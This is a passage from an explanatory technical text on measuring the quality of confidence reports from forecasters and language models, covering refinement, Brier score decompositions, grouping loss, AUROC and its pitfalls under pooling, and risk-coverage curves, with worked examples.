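DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, use refinement to compare calibrated forecasters. One forecaster is at least as refined as another if someone who saw only the first forecaster's forecasts could turn them into a calibrated copy of the second's, using random draws if necessary. B is more refined than A because anyone with B's reports can produce A's by writing 0.70 for every answer, but nobody can recover B's reports from A's. A forecaster who always gives the base rate is the least refined, and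 DeGroot and Fienberg call that forecaster "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows the base rate.

Refinement does not rank every pair of calibrated reporters. Suppose a calibrated reporter gives 1.0 to 200 of the 1,000 answers and 0.625 to the other 800. It identifies some answers that are certainly right, which B cannot do, while B identifies a group that is mostly wrong. Neither reporter's numbers can be derived from the other's, so neither is more refined. Resolution still ranks B higher, at 0.06 against 0.0225, although a user who needs a few answers that are certainly right would prefer the other reporter. All strictly proper scores agree when one calibrated reporter is more refined than another, but they can disagree about pairs like this one.

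Foster and Hart's refinement score, by contrast, is a single number defined for any reporter. It equals uncertainty minus resolution, so lower is better. A scores 0.21, and B and C each score 0.15.

Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, not on the outcomes. In *Probabilistic Forecasts, Calibration and Sharpness* (2007), Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery define it as how concentrated the forecasts are, which for confidence reports means how close they are to 0 or 1. They recommend looking for the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated. Among calibrated reporters, sharpness and resolution favour the same ones on a given set of answers, because each group's accuracy equals its confidence. Without calibration, however, a reporter can be very sharp and have zero resolution, as when it gives 0.99 to every answer.

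### The spread of the reports as a stand-in

One could also measure how much the reported confidence varies, which doesn't require knowing which answers are right. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (Yang, Tsai and Yamada, 2024) reports the variance of the confidence values and the number of distinct values alongside ECE.

Their appendix justifies the variance with Murphy's decomposition. Resolution is the variance, over all answers, of the accuracy at each answer's confidence value. If the reporter is perfectly calibrated, that accuracy equals the confidence, so resolution equals the variance of the reports. For Reporter B, whose reports have a mean of 0.70, both equal $0.6 \times 0.20^2 + 0.4 \times 0.30^2 = 0.06$.

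The equality fails without calibration. Suppose a reporter tosses a coin for each answer and reports 0.9 for heads and 0.5 for tails. Its reports have a variance of 0.04, but 70 per cent of the answers are expected to be right at both values, so its resolution is zero. The variance can also be lower than the resolution, as with Reporter C, whose reports have a variance of 0.014 and a resolution of 0.06.

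How far the two can differ depends on the reliability term. By the triangle inequality,

$$\left|\sqrt{\text{resolution}} - \text{standard deviation of reports}\right| \le \sqrt{\text{reliability}}.$$

For the coin-tossing reporter, the standard deviation and the square root of reliability are both 0.20, so resolution could be zero given this variance. If the square root of reliability were only 0.02, with the same standard deviation, resolution would lie between 0.032 and 0.048. Variance is therefore a reasonable substitute for resolution when calibration error is small, and Yang and colleagues report it together with ECE. On its own, variance shows only that the reported confidences differ. The number of distinct values is an even weaker substitute, because a reporter can use a hundred different numbers at random.

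### The Brier skill score

A model can have a low Brier score even when its confidence is uninformative. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95 has a Brier score of $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$, less than a third of B's 0.150. Its resolution is zero, and its score comes entirely from the uncertainty term.

Hoessly makes the same point with a constant forecast of 90 per cent, which scores 0.09, and warns against comparing Brier scores between datasets in which the outcome is not equally common. For language models, this warning applies even within one dataset. Weather forecasters who predict rain for the same days have the same uncertainty term because they are scored on the same outcomes, but language models that answer the same questions usually differ in accuracy, so their uncertainty terms differ. The more accurate model can therefore have the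 better Brier score even if its confidence is uninformative.

The *Brier skill score* adjusts for this by comparing a reporter with one that always gives the base rate:

$$\mathrm{Skill} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Brier}}{a(1-a)} = \frac{\text{resolution} - \text{reliability}}{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

A perfect reporter scores 1, and a negative score means that always reporting the base rate would have done better. A and the constant 0.95 both score 0, B scores 0.286 and C scores 0.029. The skill score is not strictly proper on a finite test set because its denominator is computed from the same outcomes as the Brier score, but this effect disappears as the set grows.

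The adjustment removes the effect of accuracy, but the skill score still depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. In simulations with 1,000 outcomes each, Hoessly found a median Brier score of 0.167 for exact reports when the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Adding random errors of up to 0.2 raised this to 0.179. When the true probabilities clustered around 0.5, exact reports scored 0.200. The expected base rate is 0.5 in all three cases, so the skill scores are about 0.33, 0.28 and 0.20. The reports with errors had a higher skill score than the exact reports in the clustered case because the true probabilities behind them varied more. Skill scores are therefore easiest to interpret when the reporters judge the same answers.

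The base rate can also be too easy a reference. Siegert recommends comparing forecasts with whatever would be available without them. His example uses a score for continuous quantities to evaluate forecasts of summer temperature in Europe. Basing the reference on the previous year's temperature instead of the long-run record reduced the resolution term from 0.079 to 0.043 kelvin. If H and L in the running example were two school subjects, someone who already knew the model's accuracy in each subject would learn nothing from B, and B's skill against that reference would be zero.

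### Estimating resolution

Murphy's formula requires groups of answers with identical confidence. If researchers use bins and each bin's mean confidence instead, the three terms no longer add up to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, show what is missing:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty} + V - 2\,\mathrm{Cov},$$

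where $V$ is the average variance of the reports within a bin, and $\mathrm{Cov}$ is their average covariance with correctness within a bin.

The earlier reporter with reversed confidence gives 0.68 to H and 0.73 to L, and all its reports fall in one of 15 bins. Binned reliability and resolution are both zero, so the three terms add up to 0.21. The variance term adds 0.0006, and the covariance term adds 0.012 because the covariance is negative. The total, 0.2226, is the reporter's Brier score, which can be computed without bins. It is worse than A's 0.210, so the Brier score detects the reversal that binned ECE missed.

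Stephenson and colleagues tested this on 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The actual Brier score was 0.19, and with few bins the three-term sum was up to 25 per cent too high. They add the extra terms to resolution, which makes resolution less sensitive to the number of bins. Siegert's method of subtracting scores adds them to reliability instead. Published resolution values can differ because of this choice alone, especially when the bins are wide.

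Small samples cause the opposite problem. Observed accuracies differ between bins by chance, and resolution counts these differences as information. If confidence is unrelated to correctness and $K$ bins of fixed size hold $n$ answers in total, the expected measured resolution is

$$\frac{(K-1)\,a(1-a)}{n}.$$

With ten bins, 100 answers and an accuracy of 0.70, chance inflates resolution by 0.019, nearly a third of B's true resolution. With 1,000 answers, the inflation falls to 0.002. If every answer has its own bin, even random confidence scores get the highest possible resolution. Chance also inflates the reliability term, and the two errors cancel in the Brier score.

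Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, derive a correction for this kind of between-group variance. Applied to resolution, with $n_k$ answers in bin $k$ and observed accuracies in place of true ones, it subtracts

$$\sum_k w_k \frac{a_k(1-a_k)}{n_k - 1} - \frac{a(1-a)}{n-1}$$

from the measured value. In the example with 100 answers, the average correction is 0.019, exactly the bias. The formula needs at least two answers in every bin.

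Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan avoid choosing bins in advance by using the same algorithm as in their reliability diagrams. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, the 2020 preprint of that work, describes how the algorithm finds the best-fitting accuracies that never fall as confidence rises. The algorithm can start with one group per confidence value. It merges any group that has lower accuracy than the group just below it in confidence with that group, until no such pair is left. The accuracies of the final groups serve as the recalibrated reports. *Miscalibration* is the Brier score of the original reports minus that of the recalibrated reports. *Discrimination* is the Brier score of always reporting the base rate minus that of the recalibrated reports. Neither term is ever negative, and the Brier score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty exactly.

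Their rain forecasts for Niamey show why the separate terms are useful. Uncertainty is 0.244 for all four methods, and the last column is uncertainty minus discrimination.

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European weather model, unadjusted | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.200 |
| Past rain frequencies | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.212 |
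| European weather model, statistically adjusted | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.214 |
| Purely statistical forecast | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.188 |

The unadjusted weather model has the worst Brier score, even worse than always forecasting the overall frequency of rain. But it separates wet days from dry ones better than past frequencies do, so it resembles reporter C with worse overconfidence or underconfidence. The recalibrated scores are likely better than they would be on new days, because the algorithm fits and evaluates on the same days.

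Discrimination equals Murphy's resolution when accuracy never falls as confidence rises, as with B and C. The two differ for the reporter that gives 0.68 to H and 0.73 to L. Murphy's formula, applied to the two exact values, gives a resolution of 0.06 because it doesn't depend on which group has the higher confidence. The algorithm merges the groups, which gives a discrimination of zero. Murphy's value describes what someone could learn from the confidence after discovering that it is higher for the less accurate group. Zero is the better description for a user who takes higher confidence to mean a more reliable answer.

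Discrimination still has an upward bias, since it can't be negative. For 100 answers with random confidence values, its expected value is about 0.009 under a normal approximation, roughly half the bias with ten bins.

### Grouping loss

Better confidence reports were possible only if answers given the same confidence differ in their true chance of being right. Neither zero resolution nor a single tall bar in a histogram shows whether they do.

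*Grouping loss* measures those differences. Let $q$ be an answer's true chance of being correct, given all the available information about the question, and let $a(c)$ be the accuracy among answers with confidence $c$. For the Brier score,

$$\text{grouping loss} = \mathbb{E}\left[(q - a(c))^2\right].$$

To illustrate the problem, Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe a calibrated cancer test that gives a group of patients a risk of 0.6. It might be that everyone in one half of the group has cancer, while only 20 per cent of the other half do. The grouping loss is then 0.16, and a calibration measure cannot detect it because the average risk for the whole group is correct.

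Resolution and grouping loss together equal the variance of $q$, so grouping loss is the part of the available information that the reporter fails to use. If chances are uniform within H and within L, that variance is 0.06 in the running example. A misses all of it and has a grouping loss of 0.06, while B and C capture all of it and have a grouping loss of zero. The Brier score then splits in another way:

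$$\mathrm{Brier} = \text{reliability} + \text{grouping loss} + \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)].$$

The last term is 0.15 for all three reporters, and no reporter with the same information could remove it.

Nobody observes $q$, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They sort a classifier's predictions into confidence bins and train a decision tree on half of the data. The tree divides each bin into regions according to the network's internal representation of the input. They then measure each region's accuracy on the other half. If one region of a 0.7 bin has an accuracy of 0.6 and another has 0.8, the bin combines predictions that really do differ in accuracy. Finally, they apply the small-sample correction and subtract the variation caused by grouping slightly different confidence values in one bin. The result is a lower bound because it misses differences within a region.

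They applied this method to 15 image classifiers. Most had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects. Recalibration did not remove it. One recalibrated network, ConvNeXt, was calibrated on average but strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, they found little or no grouping loss. They also tested BART, a language model, on judging whether a question belonged to a given topic. They found grouping loss on five topics absent from its fine-tuning data and no evidence of it on the five topics that were present. Since the method gives only a lower bound, a low estimate may mean that the tree failed to find the regions where accuracy differs.

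## AUROC: whether confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones

Someone who uses confidence only to decide which answers to check first needs the order of the reports, not their values. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well that order separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half:

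$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c^{+} = c^{-}),$$

where $c^{+}$ is the confidence of the correct answer and $c^{-}$ that of the wrong one. AUROC is 1 if every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. It averages 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness, and it falls below 0.5 if wrong answers tend to have the higher confidence.

### Counting pairs in the running example

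The model's 700 correct and 300 wrong answers form 210,000 pairs. For reporter B, which gives 0.90 to group H and 0.40 to group L, they divide as follows:

| Correct answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Confidence in the correct answer | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | L | 129,600 | Higher | 1 |
| H | H | 32,400 | Equal | ½ |
| L | L | 38,400 | Equal | ½ |
| L | H | 9,600 | Lower | 0 |

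The credits add up to 165,000, so B's AUROC is $165{,}000/210{,}000 = 0.786$. C ranks the two groups in the same order, so its AUROC is also 0.786. For A, every pair is a tie, which gives exactly 0.50. Reporting the same confidence for every answer always gives 0.50, whatever that confidence is and however accurate the model is, provided at least one answer is correct and at least one is wrong.

Unlike Murphy's resolution, AUROC depends on whether confidence is higher for correct answers or for wrong ones. The earlier reporter that gives 0.68 to H and 0.73 to L gets full credit only for the 9,600 pairs in the last row, and its AUROC is 0.214.

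Published formulas sometimes leave out the half credit for ties. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) and *ChainUQ* (2026), which proposes an uncertainty measure for language models, both define AUROC using only strict inequality. Taken literally, that definition gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 0.617. The 2024 paper still describes 0.5 as chance level, though constant confidence scores 0.5 only if ties earn half credit.

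The name comes from an equivalent definition, the area under a curve. If we accept every answer whose confidence is at least some threshold, the *true positive rate* is the share of correct answers accepted, and the *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers accepted. Lowering the threshold from above 1 to 0 traces a curve of the true positive rate against the false positive rate. For B, a threshold of 0.90 accepts 540 of the 700 correct answers and 60 of the 300 wrong ones, so the curve runs from (0, 0) through (0.20, 0.771) to (1, 1). The area under it is again 0.786. Any threshold accepts either all of A's answers or none, so A's curve is the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), with an area of 0.5.

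### What rescaling leaves unchanged

AUROC depends only on how the two confidence values in each pair compare, so changing the values without changing their order or ties leaves it the same. A reporter that gave 0.501 to H and 0.500 to L would score 0.786, and so would one that gave 0.9999 and 0.9998. C's overconfidence therefore does not lower its AUROC. Recalibration can remove that overconfidence and bring C's ECE from 0.194 to zero without changing its AUROC.

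*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) tests ways of estimating confidence on questions that combine text, images and sound. One way is to ask Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for the probability that its own answer is correct. Platt scaling reduced the ECE of these probabilities from 0.25 to 0.007, although their AUROC before scaling was only 0.58.

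Some recalibration methods change the ranking. A Platt curve with a negative slope reverses it and turns an AUROC of $x$ into $1-x$. In the paper on omnimodal models, several scores had negative slopes on the audio questions, where higher confidence went with more errors. Histogram binning and isotonic regression can also give the same confidence to answers that had different confidences before. If a single bin covered both of B's groups, recalibration would lower B's AUROC from 0.786 to 0.50.

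### A simulation in which difficulty alone scores well

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each. They drew each question's difficulty $d$ evenly from 0 to 1 and gave every answer to it an independent chance $1-d$ of being correct. They then compared four reporters:

- The oracle reports 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
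- The base-rate reporter gives 0.5 to every answer.
- The difficulty reporter gives $1-d$ to all ten answers to a question. The paper calls it "constant", but its confidence does vary from question to question.
- The random reporter draws a 1 with probability $1-d$, and otherwise a 0, separately for each answer.

| Reporter | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
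| Base rate | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Difficulty | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

The base-rate reporter ties with the oracle on ECE and scores at chance on AUROC, so AUROC detects the uninformative constant that ECE misses.

More troubling, the difficulty reporter has an AUROC of 0.83 even though it ignores the answers. It gives all ten answers to a question the same confidence, so its advantage above 0.5 comes entirely from comparing answers to different questions. Even the random reporter gets 0.67. It reports a confidence of 1 for two thirds of the correct answers and one third of the wrong ones, because easy questions produce more correct answers and more reports of 1.

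The difficulty reporter gives every answer to a question the same confidence, but it would still show a user who sees one answer per question which answers to check. Xia and colleagues call such methods uninformative in practice, which is too strong for that user. In the simulation, no report made without the answer key could be better, because correctness is pure chance once the difficulty is fixed. The reporter is useless, however, for choosing among several answers to the same question. A high AUROC alone doesn't show whether a reporter can tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question or only easy questions from hard ones.

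Their *sensitivity* measure tests whether confidence changes with the answer. For each question they sample ten answers and group them by meaning. Let $G_{\max}$ be the largest group and $G_{\min}$ the smallest, and let $\Delta(G, G')$ be the average absolute difference in confidence between an answer from $G$ and an answer from $G'$. Over $N$ questions,

$$\mathrm{Sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|\Delta(G_{\max,i},\,G_{\min,i}) - \Delta(G_{\max,i},\,G_{\max,i})\bigr|.$$

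The first term measures how much confidence differs between answers with different meanings, and the second measures how much it varies among answers with the same meaning. The difficulty reporter gives all ten answers the same confidence, so both terms are zero.

Sensitivity needs no correctness labels, so it can't show whether the higher confidence goes to the correct answer. A reporter that gave 0.9 to the common answer and 0.2 to the rare one would have a sensitivity of 0.7 even if the rare answer were always right. The random reporter scores 0.18 because taking the absolute value makes chance differences count as sensitivity. Xia and colleagues therefore pair sensitivity with *stability*, which is one minus the average standard deviation of confidence within the largest group. The random reporter scores 0.72 on stability, and the other three score 1.00.

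They also applied both measures to ten confidence methods on 11 language models and four question-answering datasets. The Kendall rank correlation between sensitivity and AUROC was only 0.26, compared with 0.64 between ECE and the Brier score. One method, P(IK), trains a probe on the model's activations at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. Its sensitivity was 0.00 on both SciQ and PopQA, but its AUROC averaged 0.68 on SciQ and 0.82 on PopQA. So a real confidence method can behave much like the difficulty reporter in the simulation.

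### Pooling question sets

The same effect appears when researchers combine question sets of different difficulty. Suppose a model answers 1,000 easy questions with 0.9 accuracy and 1,000 hard questions with 0.5 accuracy, and a reporter assigns each answer a confidence equal to the accuracy on its set. Within each set, the reporter's confidence is constant, so its AUROC is 0.5.

Combining the sets gives 1,400 correct and 600 wrong answers, or 840,000 pairs. In 450,000 of them the correct answer is from the easy set and the wrong one from the hard set, so the correct answer has the higher confidence. Another 340,000 pairs are ties within a set, and the remaining 50,000 are in the wrong order. The pooled AUROC is

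$$\frac{450{,}000 + 170{,}000}{840{,}000} = 0.738.$$

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes this as a weighted average. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the pairs come from the same set, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is 0.405, the AUROC within sets is 0.5 and the AUROC between sets is 0.9. Reporter B has the same structure, with an AUROC of 0.5 within each group and 0.786 overall.

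The sets can be as small as a single question. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, imagine two questions with ten answers each, nine correct for the first and one for the second. If every answer to the first question scores 1 and every answer to the second scores 0, the pooled AUROC is 0.9, but the AUROC within each question is 0.5. They then tested four scores based on token probabilities with five language models. Averaged over three benchmarks, all four scores predicted which questions a model tends to answer correctly better than they predicted which answers to the same question were correct.

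As the number of questions grows, pairs of answers to the same question become a tiny share of all pairs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) examines predictors of whether an AI agent will fail at a multi-step task, using datasets in which agents attempted the same tasks repeatedly. More than 99.93 per cent of the pairs compared attempts by different models or at different tasks. A predictor given only each task's difficulty reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.945, but its AUROC within tasks was exactly 0.500.

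Bulut notes that with one attempt per problem, $\lambda$ is zero and a pooled AUROC contains no comparisons between attempts at the same problem. To show the consequence, Bulut closely reconstructed a published method that predicts from the first few tokens whether a reasoning model will succeed. After four tokens, the reconstruction had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 but a within-problem AUROC of 0.496.

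Differences between models can inflate a pooled AUROC too. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) pools attempts by many agents and predicts success from the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. Assigning every task the same difficulty still gave an AUROC of 0.715, because some agents are better than others. Assigning each task its benchmark's average difficulty raised this to 0.806, although these predictions can't distinguish tasks within a benchmark.

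Pooling can also hide good discrimination. Suppose a reporter gives correct answers 0.9 and wrong answers 0.8 in one set, but 0.3 and 0.2 in another. Its AUROC is 1 within each set. If the sets are equally large and half the answers in each are correct, a quarter of all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer have the correct answer at 0.3 and the wrong one at 0.8. These pairs are ranked in the wrong order, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75. With ten such sets whose confidence ranges don't overlap, it would be 0.55.

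One reporter can therefore have a higher AUROC than another on every question set but a lower one on the combined set. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, looked for such reversals among 35 uncertainty methods, using 11,019 answers that one language model gave on four tasks. In half of the data, there were 239 pairs in which one method beat the other on all four tasks. In 66 of these pairs, the winner lost on some mixture of the tasks. Converting each method's scores to ranks within each task removed all 66 reversals, which suggests that differences in scale between tasks caused them. AUROC stays the same when one order-preserving change is applied to all the scores, but a separate change for each task can alter how answers from different tasks compare.

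The count of 66 depends on how a correct answer is defined. The researchers had found 62 such reversals in the other half of the data, and only 13 of them persisted in this half under all three of their definitions.

The paper on omnimodal models found a reversal without searching over mixtures. On its four question sets combined, a score based on how widely a model's sampled answers spread had a higher AUROC (0.637) than one based on how closely the reasoning matched the input (0.612). But the second score had the higher average AUROC over the four sets, 0.610 against 0.602. The paper uses the average as its main result.

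Averaging discards comparisons that some users need, so it isn't always appropriate. Someone who has time to check 50 answers from a mix of subjects benefits from confidence that identifies the harder subject, and pooled AUROC reflects that benefit. Someone choosing among several answers to one question needs the AUROC within questions. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues make the same distinction for agents. Knowing which tasks are hard helps to decide where to spend computation, they note, but deciding whether to stop a failing attempt requires information about that attempt.

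If a dataset has only one answer per question, researchers can at least check how well the question alone predicts correctness. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) finds that subject area and question format let a predictor score well without any information about the model's answer. When a dataset has several attempts per task, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) replaces each confidence value with the average for its task and recomputes AUROC. This makes every comparison within a task a tie, so the new AUROC shows how much differences in difficulty between tasks contribute to the original score.

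### Few errors and wrong labels

AUROC becomes unreliable when a model makes few errors, however many questions it answers. With a single wrong answer, it is just the share of correct answers that have higher confidence than that one. In general, if confidence is unrelated to correctness and has no ties, the standard deviation of AUROC with $n_c$ correct and $n_w$ wrong answers is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_c + n_w + 1}{12\,n_c\,n_w}}.$$

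If confidence is random, the standard error of AUROC on 1,000 questions is 0.020 with 300 errors, 0.042 with 50 and 0.092 with ten. A model that answers 99 per cent of these questions correctly could therefore easily show an AUROC of 0.6 with random confidence. Very small test sets can even give a perfect AUROC. Bulut reports an AUROC of 1.0 for predictions from difficulty alone on two test sets of 16 and 11 cases. If two of 11 attempts succeeded, random scores would rank both successes above all nine failures in one trial out of 55.

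A common way to express this uncertainty is the *bootstrap*, which resamples the test set with replacement many times and recomputes AUROC each time. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of errors in medical language models, gives 95 per cent bootstrap intervals because a single AUROC value can look strong and still be unstable. Repeating an evaluation on the same questions does not replace the bootstrap. In the paper on omnimodal models, the AUROC for agreement among samples had a standard deviation of 0.005 across 100 repetitions with different data splits and tie-breaks, while the bootstrap interval over questions ran from 0.576 to 0.618.

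Neither method corrects wrong labels, which distort AUROC most when real errors are rare. Suppose a model makes 50 errors, its true AUROC is 0.90, and a faulty grader also marks 50 random correct answers as wrong. Half of the recorded errors are then actually correct answers, which confidence can't separate from the other correct answers, so the measured AUROC falls to 0.70.

Non-random labelling mistakes can raise AUROC instead. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) found that an automatic grader had rejected many correct answers because they appeared inside longer sentences. The grader missed 53 per cent of one model's correct answers and 26 per cent of another's. After partial correction, Mistral-7B's AUROC fell from 0.855 to 0.792, which moved it from first to third among four models.

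### Coarse confidence scales

Stated confidence often takes only a few values. Cacioli cites Dai's finding that more than 78 per cent of responses on a 0 to 100 scale fell on three round numbers. The omnimodal study used five verbal levels with Gemini, whose responses never included the second.

Each pair of answers that ends up on the same level earns half credit, which usually pulls a good reporter's AUROC towards 0.5. The difficulty reporter in Xia and colleagues' simulation shows how much. With exact numbers its AUROC is 0.833. Rounding them to $K$ equally wide levels reduces this by $1/(3K^2)$:

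| Levels | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exact numbers | 0.833 |
| 5 | 0.820 |
| 3 | 0.796 |
| 2 | 0.750 |

A five-point confidence scale lowers AUROC only slightly if the model uses all five points. If it uses only two, part of the gap between its AUROC and that of a continuous measure, such as token probabilities, comes from the coarse scale. That part still matters to users, because they can't rank answers that have the same confidence.

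### Precision and recall

AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of errors, as long as the distributions of confidence among correct answers and among wrong answers stay the same. That helps in comparing models of different accuracy, but it can make confidence look more useful than it is when errors are rare. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and assigns low confidence to 80 of the wrong answers and 10 per cent of the correct ones. With only two confidence levels, AUROC is $(1 + 0.80 - 0.10)/2 = 0.85$, but only 7.5 per cent of the 1,070 low-confidence answers are wrong. If half of all answers were wrong, the same rates would give the same AUROC, but 89 per cent of the low-confidence answers would be wrong.

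When the aim is to find errors, *precision* is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and *recall* is the share of wrong answers that are flagged. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes both across all confidence thresholds. *ChainUQ* recommends this measure when the numbers of correct and wrong answers are very unequal.

The chance level of the area under the precision-recall curve for errors depends on the error rate, whereas AUROC's is always 0.5. A model that reports the same confidence for every answer can flag only all of them or none, so its precision equals the error rate, 0.30 in the running example. Flagging B's lower-confidence group finds 80 per cent of the errors with a precision of 0.60. Finding the rest requires flagging every answer, which lowers the precision to 0.30. Weighting each precision by the recall it adds gives an area of $0.8 \times 0.60 + 0.2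 \times 0.30 = 0.54$ for B and C, compared with 0.30 for A.

*ChainUQ* computes the precision-recall area with correct answers as the target. With that target, B and C score 0.85 and A scores 0.70. If a model with 95% accuracy gave every answer the same confidence, it would score 0.95 with correct answers as the target and 0.05 with errors as the target, so a precision-recall area is hard to interpret without knowing the error rate and the target.

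### Signal-detection measures

Psychologists who study how well people judge their own answers also object that AUROC partly reflects how well someone performs the task. Signal detection theory describes a choice between two options as a comparison of noisy evidence with a threshold. $d'$ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence when one option is correct and the average when the other is. Errors occur mostly when the evidence is close to the threshold, which is also when a sensible person reports low confidence. When $d'$ is larger, confidence based on the same evidence as the choice separates right from wrong choices better, even if the person is no better at judging confidence.

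*Meta-$d'$* corrects for this. It is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual $d'$ gives the *M-ratio*, which is 1 when the ratings reflect all the evidence available for the choice.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied AUROC and M-ratio to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative. Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC closely followed $d'$, with a rank correlation of 0.9. In one comparison where both the model and the task differed, DeepSeek had the higher AUROC but Mistral had the higher M-ratio. The two measures mostly agreed when comparing models on the same task.

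The M-ratio is poorly suited to open-ended questions, where there are no two options to choose between. An earlier version of Cacioli's paper applied it to them by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two options. Cacioli has since withdrawn those results because this method computes $d'$ and meta-$d'$ from the same table of correctness and confidence, which forces their ratio to be near 1. The remaining differences between models mainly reflected the shape of their confidence distributions.

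Cacioli instead divides the mutual information between confidence and correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness. This equals the resolution term of the logarithmic score divided by its uncertainty term, so it is 0 for reporter A and 0.24 for B and C. Cacioli tested the measure on four open models with seven to nine billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions. On both sets, it ranked the models in the same order as AUROC.

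## Risk-coverage curves and the area under them

AUROC measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, but it doesn't give the error rate among the most confident answers. That error rate matters in *selective prediction*, where a system answers only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains or passes the question to a person. A *risk-coverage curve* plots the error rate among answered questions against the share of questions the system answers.

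In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) traces the idea to Chow's work on letting pattern-recognition systems reject doubtful cases, and credits El-Yaniv and Wiener with the formal theory. Their 2010 paper, *On the Foundations of Noise-Free Selective Classification*, is the usual source for the two quantities on the curve, which are *coverage*, the share of answers the system keeps, and *selective risk*, the error rate among those answers.

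### Building the curve

To draw a risk-coverage curve for $n$ answers:

1. Sort the answers from most to least confident.
2. Keep the first $k$ answers and compute the share of them that are wrong, $R_k$.
3. Plot $R_k$ against the coverage $k/n$, for every $k$ from 1 to $n$.

The area under the curve, *AURC*, is the average of these error rates. With $e_i = 1$ if the answer in place $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right,

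$$R_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i, \qquad \mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k.$$

A lower AURC is better. If five answers, ranked from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the error rates as each answer is added are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and the AURC is their mean, 0.197.

Every curve ends on the right at the model's overall error rate, because the system keeps every answer there. Useful confidence makes the curve fall towards the left. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, plot the curve for an image classifier on 10,000 CIFAR-100 images. The classifier's error rate is about 0.29 at full coverage and about 0.06 when it keeps only the more confident half of its answers.

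The error rate can also rise as coverage falls. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested a malware detector called CADE, which treats an app as doubtful if it lies far from the examples of its class. On their main dataset, the errors were concentrated among the apps close to those examples, so discarding the doubtful apps raised the error rate among the rest.

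### The curves for the three reporters

In the running example, reporter A gives every answer the same confidence, so any selection by confidence is a random draw. With ties broken at random, its expected error rate is 0.30 at every coverage. B and C both put group H ahead of group L. Up to 60 per cent coverage they keep only answers from H, with an error rate of 0.10. Beyond that point they add answers from L, of which 60 per cent are wrong, and the error rate at coverage $\varphi$ is

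$$\frac{0.06 + 0.6(\varphi - 0.6)}{\varphi} = 0.6 - \frac{0.3}{\varphi}.$$

A perfect ranking would put all 700 correct answers first and make no errors until 70 per cent coverage.

| Coverage | 20% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B and C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.30 |
| Perfect ranking | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.30 |

A's AURC is 0.30. For B and C it is

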